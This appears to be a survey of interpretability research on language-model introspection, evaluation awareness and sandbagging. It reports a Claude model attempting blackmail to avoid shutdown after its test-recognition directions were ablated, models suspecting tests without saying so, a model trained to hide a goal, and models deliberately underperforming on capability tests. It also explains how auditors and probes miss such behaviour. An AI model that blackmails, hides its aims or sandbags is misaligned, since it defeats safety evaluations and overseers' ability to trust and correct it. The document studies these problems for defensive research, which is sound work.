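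Performance on two-step recall fell almost to zero. On translation, summaries, analogies, a simple cipher and sonnets, the model did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 normally does. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

Performance dropped sharply on open trivia questions but held up on multiple-choice questions, although both depend on stored facts. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that held up as more automatic, which doesn't quite fit this result. Perhaps it matters whether the model has to produce an answer or only choose one.

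The workspace idea also requires a mechanism for spreading information. Gurnee and colleagues searched for attention heads that amplify J-lens vectors and copy them faithfully to later positions, and called the top 1% "broadcast heads". Removing these heads lowered Sonnet 4.5's rate of reporting an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. Removing the broadcast heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for the random heads, so general damage is unlikely to explain the drop in reporting.

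This is good grade 2 evidence, but it seems to be about naming a thought rather than noticing it. In the basic version of this test, the model's answer already contains a claim to have detected a thought, and the researchers look at which concept the model names next. That would explain why attention matters so much in this test, while removing whole attention layers in Gemma3-27B hardly affected whether the model noticed a thought.

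The hypothesis also predicts that, if a model reasons with concepts it is disposed to express, training that changes what it would say when asked should change what it does when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when interrupted in the middle of tasks. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and now had to report its progress. Training lowered its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 related words raised it back to 0.22 but had no effect on the untrained model. On a second benchmark, where role-play instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05 and ablation raised it only to 0.23.

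### How far the comparison with the brain goes

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the J-space a landmark in consciousness research, but they also list differences from the human workspace. In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either sets off a sudden, widespread response, known as ignition, or dies away. In their first draft, they noted that nobody had shown this for the J-space. They also thought its capacity of about 25 concepts looked high, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory.

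Experiments added during Dehaene and Naccache's exchange with the Anthropic researchers partly address both points. When Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names, activations in early layers changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the network's depth onward, they were close to the activations for one country or the other. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens readouts at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether these limits resemble human ones.

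The model differs from the brain in two other ways. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, because its directions run through the same units that process everything else, and a transformer lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of dedicated neurons largely irrelevant to whether machines can achieve conscious processing, and suggest that successive layers and tokens may partly make up for the missing loops. They add that Claude lacks a body and enduring episodic memory, and has a different sense of self.

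These objections are about consciousness and the brain, and a workspace without ignition could still determine what a model can report. Some of the limits that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge are more serious for self-report. They don't know what makes a concept enter the J-space, and they can't predict whether a given task will use it. A well-practised behaviour might bypass the J-space completely. They also found a J-space in a base model, and the base models tested for noticing injections have all failed, so a workspace is probably not enough for introspection.

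### From injected concepts to ordinary questions

Users ask models why they chose something, how sure they are, and how they worked it out. An anomaly detector is little help in answering these questions because it responds to activations that depart from what the context would normally produce, and ordinary motives and calculations are part of what it normally produces. The gate circuit therefore doesn't explain ordinary self-report, even in Gemma3-27B.

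Lindsey came closer with an experiment on intentions. He gave Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected "bread" into its activations on the earlier sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the forced reply, didn't have this effect.

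The model's answer depends partly on a stored trace of the output it was going to produce. This is grade 2 evidence for one narrow kind of report about intentions. The most effective layer was just over halfway through the network, earlier than for noticing injected thoughts, so the mechanism is probably different. The model also invented reasons why bread had come to mind, which is a reason not to trust the rest of such a report.

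A relevant concept can also be in the J-space without the model mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then forced it to begin an answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, so the J-space contained some sign of conflict, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue fluently for the rejected option. By contrast, when they forced it to state a factual error or a preference that plainly didn't fit someone else, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

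Models can sometimes describe dispositions they acquired in training. Lindsey describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues in which GPT-4o learned to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, and could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that even a single added vector could sometimes give a model both a disposition and the ability to describe it. But the vector might produce the behaviour and the description separately. This would be what Morris and Plunkett (2025) call causal bypassing, where an intervention makes a self-report accurate without acting through the state being reported.

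Reports of uncertainty are better explained, though the explanation doesn't involve much introspection. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that larger models could estimate fairly well whether their answers were correct. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features that make the model decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names that suppress them. This resembles the gate circuit, in which evidence switches off a default "no". But the mechanism that recognises a name seems to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about the person. Haiku can therefore be right that it knows about someone without retrieving any facts about them, and it can be wrong when a name is familiar but the facts are missing. This account of when Haiku declines to answer merits grade 3 for the few prompts that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

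Reports of experience also depend on the J-space, but apparently not only when models describe themselves. Ablating part of it made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both their own processing and a person opening a letter from someone that person hadn't heard from in years.

Ordinary self-report remains at grade 0 for reasoning and for motives in general. The workspace hypothesis suggests why reports about reasoning go wrong, though. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 appear in its lens readouts. The operations that produce such values, like Haiku's lookup of last digits, may never enter the J-space. If so, a model might be able to report which numbers it computed but not how.

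Researchers could test whether Opus 4.5 draws on its internal state when it reports an intermediate result. While the model does the calculation, they could replace its internal representation of 21, the sum in brackets, with that of 25, then ask what the sum was. They would have to hide the final answer from the model so that it couldn't work backwards. Rereading the problem would give 21, so an answer of 25 would have to come from the altered state.

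## Situational awareness: what a model knows of itself and of being tested

Situational awareness is wider than introspection, which concerns a model's own computation. It covers what a model knows about itself and its present circumstances, and how it uses that knowledge. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It may know which company trained it but fail to notice that researchers invented the emails it is reading, or it may notice and behave no differently.

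| Ability | Example question | How benchmarks measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about itself | Which company trained you? | Score the answers against the facts |
| Recognising its circumstances | Did this message come from a real user or from a test? | Have the model judge labelled transcripts |
| Acting on either | Answer in French if you are a language model, and in German if you are a person | Check whether the behaviour fits the facts, or changes when only the framing changes |

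The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) has questions of all three kinds. Although a memorised answer didn't count as introspection, it counts as situational awareness because a model can use a memorised fact about itself as well as any other.

Most research on the internals of situational awareness concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This ability can make safety tests unreliable, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass them and then behave differently with real users.

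### Telling a test from a conversation

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey of open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, testing 37 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use.

The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714, and 24 of the 37 models beat the chance score of 0.5. On the same transcripts, human annotators had reached 0.819 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.789. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07.

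A model could distinguish tests from real requests fairly well by format alone, because benchmark questions tend to have lettered options and stiff phrasing. To separate format from purpose, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts by Devbunova (2026) that include tests in casual language and real requests laid out like a benchmark. A model that recognises only the format would misclassify both.

The best score fell to 0.622, and it came from Gemma 3 1B, one of the smallest models, so it may be partly luck. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. It classified almost all prompts in benchmark format as tests, including the real requests.

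Nayan and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's margin above chance nearly disappeared between two sets of prompts, falling from 0.176 to 0.008. The two sets differ in more than format, though, and the paper gives no single figure for how much apparent awareness comes from format.

They also added different sentences to harmful requests and counted how often 35 models complied. Compliance averaged 18.0% for the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models complied less because they believed they were being tested, the two sentences should have had opposite effects. More likely, both just made the models more careful.

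### What a probe picks up

All of that is grade 0 evidence. Linear probes provide grade 1 evidence, with some reservations. Nayan and colleagues probed each layer to distinguish test-like from deployment-like questions about oversight, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.86.

That figure comes from layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B. The average over the model's layers was 0.56, and picking the best layer inflates the result. Models of this size were also close to chance at telling the chat transcripts apart, so the probe may have found information that the model barely uses. Across all the models, probe signal strength didn't predict how well a model recognised tests (correlation −0.11).

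One experiment shows how easy it is to read too much into a probe. Researchers added a line before each oversight question saying that the Assistant was an AI undergoing testing. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 42.7%, but a probe trained on the original questions still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, at 0.991. The researchers concluded that the line destroyed the model's answer but not its internal representation.

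A more mundane explanation is that the model answered "test" more often because it had just read that it was being tested. This lowered its score on the deployment questions, but it is hardly a failure of awareness. The probe could succeed by recognising the wording of the original question, which was still in the prompt. A representation of the model's own belief should have shifted towards "test" on every prompt, but AUROC can't detect a uniform shift because it only measures ranking.

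Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided part of this problem. They built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The probe direction at layer $\ell$ is the average difference in activations, rescaled to unit length:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(h_\ell(\text{user}_i)-h_\ell(\text{evaluator}_i)\right)$$

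They applied it to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, it separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Format could still have helped it separate them, because the chats and benchmark questions differ in style, even though the training pairs hardly do.

A judge model found no mention of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe was nearly useless for predicting which prompts would lead to such a mention. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than the best result from random directions.

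Heidari and colleagues could also see when the signal appears during training in the Olmo 3 models, which have public checkpoints. The base models already had it, supervised fine-tuning strengthened it, and later training left its direction almost unchanged. This agrees with the effect of instruction tuning in the larger survey.

### Steering towards "test"

If the model uses the probe directions, adding them should change its behaviour. When Heidari and colleagues steered towards the evaluator side, models mentioned evaluation more, by up to about 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 3 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in the 32B version. Steering the other way had little effect because the models already mentioned evaluation very little.

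Nayan and colleagues found that steering one layer had almost no effect on whether models recognised tests. Steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once changed its behaviour on three tasks:

- Its AUROC on the chat transcripts fell from 0.676 to 0.552, because it now called 85% of the tests and 83% of the real conversations tests.
- On the oversight questions, it labelled every deployment prompt an evaluation.
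- On 200 harmful requests, attacks succeeded 7.5 percentage points more often.

Random vectors of the same size had none of these effects. The control looks less convincing for steering away from "test", which lowered the AUROC to 0.601, because a random vector lowered it to 0.608.

On harmful requests, steering towards "test" oddly made the model less safe, whereas telling models about a grader had made them more careful. Perhaps the vector represents something like "this is only an exercise" rather than "someone is marking this". The evidence that steering changes behaviour is therefore grade 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, but it doesn't establish what the vector represents.

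Models can also learn to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report when they had been steered. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it hadn't seen in training, with no false alarms. A model that can do this might take the steering itself as a sign of a test. Before fine-tuning, the same models rarely noticed steering, so detection probably doesn't explain the results above. The fine-tuned models were also easier to steer towards wrong answers, even though they could detect the steering.

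### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

The best-known causal experiment used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model would attempt blackmail. They gave it the role of an email assistant at an invented company, where emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day.

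The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock". They removed the corresponding directions at every token position in the layers where they think the workspace operates. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
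|---|---|---|
| Says in its reasoning that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the J-lens vector for "fictional" makes it harder for the model to write "this is fictional" regardless of what it has recognised. The blackmail row doesn't have this problem, since the tokens whose vectors were removed have nothing to do with blackmail. Something represented in those directions was helping to prevent blackmail, and recognition of the test is the obvious candidate.

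That makes evaluation awareness one cause of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in this scenario. There must be others, because the altered model still declined in 167 of 180 runs, often on the grounds that "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". The 7% rate is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail a real executive, because the emails were as contrived as before and the model had lost some of its ability to notice that.

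Gurnee and colleagues compare the ablated model only with the unmodified one. A control that removed 28 unrelated directions would have shown how much of the effect comes from damaging the model in general. A few of the tokens, such as "sham" and the fragment "fals", might also matter for reasoning about honesty. The result gets grade 2, and the control with unrelated directions still needs to be run.

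### Awareness that a model does not state

Researchers mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading what a model writes, which misses any suspicion the model keeps to itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that can look for it. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation $h$ in English, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

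$$\|h-R(D(h))\|^2$$

where $D$ is the describer and $R$ the rebuilder. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies start out trained on ordinary summaries, which seems to keep the text in plain English. The descriptions still invent details often, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than single claims.

They applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of them mentioned a test. In one blackmail run, the model never wrote that it suspected anything, but one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

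The model showed signs of suspecting a test at a rate above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two transcripts out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% of conversations on claude.ai.

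Nobody can check a reading of evaluation awareness against what the model really believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reading changes in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away. On 11 evaluations, rewriting the prompts to sound like real use lowered the reading or left it unchanged. In one rewrite, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab.

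A much cruder measure gives similar results. Gurnee and colleagues took the J-lens scores of two words, "fictional" and "simulation", and subtracted the average score of a hundred unrelated words. The describer had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts. The two-word score separated these from a sample of the unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853. It also fell on all 11 evaluations after the realism edits, but on four of the 16 evaluations it was no higher than in ordinary coding sessions.

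This is good grade 1 evidence of unstated awareness in a frontier model. The percentages mean little on their own, because sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare evaluations or conditions. In the blackmail evaluation, their tool found awareness less often than the model stated it, because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss one remark in a response of several thousand.

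### What the system cards report

The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its major models now include this kind of internal analysis. For example, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on probing and inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation awareness.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the corresponding result from Anthropic's card for that model. Inhibiting the representations led to "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two readings. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

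Unlike the first reading, the second predicts that the representations should also be active on real attempts at misuse, and that inhibiting them there should make the model comply more. Anthropic has the traffic to check this, and thezvi also says it shouldn't be hard to test.

For Claude Mythos Preview, the internal analysis suggested that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. This figure comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card. It also breaks the results down by turn:

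| What the analysis found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Stated in the output only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Anthropic considers the 29% low enough that, together with other evidence, it still has a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour. The last two rows of the table are a reason for caution. The model stated its awareness in 1.1% of turns, but the internal method clearly detected that awareness in only 0.3%. If the method misses most of the stated cases, it could also be missing many unstated ones.

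Later model cards still report the problem. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, notes that the model stated awareness of being tested more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite, but Anthropic seems confident that they were wrong. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always verbalise.

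Heidari and colleagues cite documents in which Google and OpenAI also report evaluation awareness in their models. They mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output too often included the claim that it was being tested.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, and OpenAI reported that the rate of such statements rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. This is a count of what a model wrote, so it is grade 0 evidence. The rise could mean that the model suspected tests more often, or only that it became more willing to say so.

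### Facts that training leaves behind

Some clues to a test come from a model's training rather than the prompt. When Opus 4.6 worked on SWE-bench Verified, descriptions of its activations sometimes named the benchmark, which it can only have known about from training. Researchers already have to plan around such knowledge. For an auditing exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know the paper the exercise came from.

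Using such knowledge without a reminder in the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning. In an early demonstration in 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one that always answers in German. When prompted as that chatbot, a model tended to answer in German, though it had never seen an example of the chatbot doing so.

The auditing exercise used a more elaborate case, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden aim. They first trained it on synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

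When asked for a three-ingredient omelette, this model may add chocolate, even if the prompt doesn't mention reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations at the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn into descriptions. These mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the model was asked generic questions.

Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The model may retrieve the general fact first and then turn it into something specific, much as "Texas" comes before "Austin".

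The describer started as a copy of the same model, so its weights also contained the Oxford study. It could have detected an activation related to chocolate and produced the study from those weights. That possibility is less worrying because Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used a different tool to find features for reward-model bias at the same token. The readings get grade 1.

Wang and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, offer a simple explanation for many cases of out-of-context reasoning. Fine-tuning may do little more than add the same vector to the activations on every prompt, which pushes the model towards a general concept. This is a partial account, at grade 2, of how fine-tuning can affect a model's responses to unrelated prompts. It explains general dispositions better than knowledge of specific facts, because a constant vector can't easily encode who wrote a study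 or what it found.

The training of Claude Haiku 4.5 on ethical reflections, described in the previous section, is also grade 2 evidence that training can implant concepts that later guide behaviour.

### From clues to a choice

To explain evaluation awareness in the blackmail scenario, someone would have to trace how Sonnet 4.5 gets from a set of emails to the judgement "this is fictional", and from that judgement to a refusal. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published account of either step for a frontier model.

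The clues scattered through the prompt, such as a convenient affair, a shutdown on the same day and slightly too tidy emails, may each mean little alone. The realism edits show that surface features of a prompt matter, but not how the network combines them. Researchers could test this by varying the clues separately. Suppose each of two clues raises the J-lens score for "fictional" by 1. If both together raise it by 2, the model may simply be summing evidence, as the carriers behind the gates in Gemma3-27B seem to do. If they raise it by 5, some component probably detects the combination, and researchers could look for it.

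Researchers also don't know where a model keeps its knowledge of itself. The simplest guess is that it stores "Anthropic trained me" like any other fact and looks it up when it processes the start of the Assistant's turn. The features found at that token fit this guess but don't establish it. Researchers could test it by taking the activation at that token from a run in which the system prompt gives the model a different identity, then patching it into an ordinary run. If the model then gave the other identity's developer, name and training date, one vector would be enough to retrieve them all. If only the name changed, the facts would have to come from several places. Until someone runs this experiment, self-knowledge in frontier models stays at grade 0.

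The step from judgement to action is slightly better covered, thanks to a very simple case. Opus 4.6 is given a system prompt containing a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd number. It answers 42 and never mentions the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gives an odd number. Descriptions of its activations suggest that it represented both the reward for even numbers and the possibility of an alignment test.

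Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited these descriptions, changing "reward" to "penalty", and turned the change into a steering vector. They added the vector at a single token, the bracket that closes the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers far more often than it did with a random vector, so its representation of what the grader rewards precedes and affects its choice of number. This result is grade 2 for one prompt, on which the model's behaviour is fragile anyway, and it concerns the reward rather than the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

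Nobody has traced what happens between that bracket and the answer. This may be the most practical place to start, because "42" is short enough for an attribution graph, while a refusal to blackmail and most deliberate underperformance on a test take hundreds of tokens.

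## Sandbagging: deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do worse on it. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how heavily to guard a model, so a model that hid such an ability could reach users with too few safeguards. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". Under this definition, the model must have the ability that the test measures, and the low score must serve some purpose.

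### One wrong answer, five explanations

Suppose a test of laboratory skills describes cells that grow well for a week, then die the day after a change of growth medium. The question is what the researcher should check first: (A) the microscope, (B) the new batch of medium, (C) the label on the flask or (D) the age of the incubator. The correct answer is B, and the grading software marks the model's response wrong.

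| Explanation | What happened | What should raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model doesn't know why the cells died | Teaching it |
| Refusal | It wrote a warning about biology instead of a letter | Counting refusals separately |
| Poor elicitation | It needed to reason first, but the prompt allowed only a letter | A better prompt |
| Random error | It usually answers B, but the system happened to sample A | Asking several times |
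| Sandbagging | It could have answered B, but gave A because of what a good score would lead to | Removing the reason, or the computation that acts on it |

Refusals are the easiest form of underperformance to spot, but they can distort a score badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern. Counting refusals and deliberately partial answers as correct raises the score to 90%, above the threshold.

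Developers can also lower a model's performance from outside the model. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the system card for Anthropic's Fable said the model's behaviour would silently degrade if a separate classifier detected someone using the model to develop frontier language models. Forethought calls this sandbagging, but the classifier triggers the degradation, so there is no strategy inside the model to explain.

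### Why a score cannot settle it

A sandbagging model and an ignorant one can give the same answer to every question on a multiple-choice test, but the causes of their wrong answers differ. Sandbagging involves intent, though this needn't resemble a human wish. It is enough that the model internally represents some consequence of its score and that this representation causes it to answer wrongly.

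A score far below chance can be evidence of sandbagging. On two-option questions, random guessing gets about half right. The chance of guessing 30 or fewer correctly out of 100 is about 1 in 25,000, so a score that low suggests that the model identifies the right answers and avoids them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake an impairment.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters to underperform on ten-option questions. None scored below 15.6% in any subject, which is above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it by favouring the letters E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, so it wasn't avoiding right answers.

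In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked two frontier models to answer four-option questions at a given fraction of their normal accuracy.

| Requested share | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% (when asked for 30%) |

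Guessing would give 25%, so to score 1.2% a model has to identify the right answer to nearly every question and choose another. But both models were told to underperform, so the score isn't evidence of whether they would do so without being instructed. An auditor would be unlikely to mistake 1.2% for a real lack of ability, and the models were also bad at hitting their target scores.

### Four stages

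To sandbag, a model has to recognise a situation in which to underperform, have the right answer, decide not to give it, and produce a wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake. Each stage could involve different parts of the network.

Recognising an occasion to sandbag overlaps with evaluation awareness, which researchers can partly read from activations. But the model must also connect a good score with an unwelcome result. The experiments on evaluation awareness don't show how a network makes that connection, so this part of the stage is still at grade 0.

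A model that deliberately underperforms may compute the right answer and then override it, or it may have the ability in its weights but not use it. Written reasoning sometimes suggests an override. In an example from *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a model worked out that 385 + 898 = 1283 and then chose 1265. Replacing the written reasoning restored the right answer for some kinds of task, but not for coding. Some models wrote that they would underperform but then submitted the correct answer.

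That paper found no sandbagging that bypassed the written reasoning completely. This may not hold for newer models. GPT-6 Astra can do some tasks that take a person about half an hour without writing any reasoning, and choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer should take far less computation.

### Tracing the decision

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) come closest to tracing the decision to underperform. They made Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B answer easy science questions wrongly. Some versions were instructed to do this, while others had learned to do it either whenever the prompt lacked a password or whenever it mentioned an evaluation.

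At each layer, Tan and colleagues subtracted the average activation in sandbagging runs from the average in honest runs, and rescaled the difference to a direction $v$ of length 1. During a sandbagging run, they then set the activation's component along $v$ to its honest average $t$:

$$h' = h + (t - h\cdot v)\,v$$

If the component is −6 and the honest average is 2, the edit adds 8 units of $v$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Editing a single layer restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs. The median was 96%.

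Tan and colleagues offer an explanation for why the edit's layer matters. Early layers write a sandbagging signal along $v$, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. An edit made too early fails because later layers write the signal again, while one made too late fails because the answer is already determined. The layer that wrote the signal most strongly was a good predictor of the best layer to edit (correlation 0.84), but the predicted range is only approximate. In one Llama run, the writing peaked at layer 15 and the answer was determined near layer 22, but the edit worked at layers 11 to 19.

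In some of the failed runs, writing and commitment overlapped. In one Mistral run, even editing all the candidate layers at once restored only 16% of the lost accuracy. The edit also failed on a fourth kind of model, in which sandbagging changes the entire activation across a band of layers.

In the password models, inserting the attention keys and values that the password would have produced restored full performance. It had to, because the network then computes what it would have computed with the password in the prompt. Surprisingly, a wrong password in the same format worked equally well. These models seem to detect something like the presence of a code rather than the exact string.

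This is strong grade 2 evidence for small open models, but it isn't clear that $v$ represents a decision. In these models, the cue and the behaviour nearly always occur together, so $v$ could equally represent the cue. Distinguishing the two would require a model that detects the cue but still answers as well as it can. The edit also doesn't show that the model had already computed the right answer, since later layers might compute it only after the edit.

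In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied four larger open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the outputs of attention heads varied together across 400 questions, and sorted the heads into groups that were closely connected in honest runs. When the prompt gave the models an incentive to answer wrongly, connections within groups became rarer by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, across all four models and all four grouping methods. Rewording the honest prompt shifted the frequency of these connections by up to 0.24 points, so the smallest falls are not much larger than the effect of wording.

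Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. This result is also grade 2, although it doesn't explain what those heads do.

### Producing a believable mistake

Gan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score at chosen levels. It came within 1.9 points of its targets on average, much closer than the frontier models came by following instructions. But at the lowest settings, it chose D in up to 97% of its new errors on multiple-choice questions. Two Llama models favoured A.

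Much of this comes from the model leaning towards one letter, regardless of which answer was correct. At one setting, training had raised the logit for D by about 1.14 on every question, which multiplies the odds of D against any other letter by $e^{1.14}\approx 3.1$. The answers the model was least sure of changed first. When Gan and colleagues subtracted the shift, accuracy rose from 53% to 73%, and the share of D answers fell from 70% to 13%. This merits grade 2 for that model.

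Llama-3-8B did something similar when Cacioli told it to underperform. Gan and colleagues note that in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the mix of answer letters hardly changed when the options were shuffled.

When people sorted the trained model's errors into types, such as faulty calculation or misreading, the mix matched that of a weaker model. But how often it chose each answer letter still revealed the sandbagging, as did the difficulty of the questions it got wrong. At the same accuracy as the weaker model, it missed more easy questions and fewer hard ones. Its errors were closer to natural ones in tasks that involved calling software tools, where there are no answer letters to favour.

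### Auditing Games for Sandbagging

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from FAR.AI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models for the main game. Two, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three (Baobab, Maple and Yew) were benign, but two had odd, harmless habits. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

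In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and was not allowed to train the models. It classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said only Cedar was fit to deploy.

The failure was largely due to black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest weaker model, so reading its transcripts did not reveal that it was sandbagging. The blue team also tried many prompts and looked for unexpected improvements, but benign models often improved as much as Cedar did, even with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses.

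Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers added that did nothing. The blue team already had the original model as a trusted reference. They expected a model of Yew's apparent size to be more capable, so they were suspicious of its ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had just failed.

Linear probes for deception did better. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and lower when the password was in the prompt. But the probes also responded to harmless habits, such as Baobab's double negatives, and they didn't work on Oak. The blue team didn't trust them enough to go against the other evidence. Deception probes had performed consistently well in an earlier study, *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, but the models in that study were simply following an instruction to sandbag, which was evidently an easier test.

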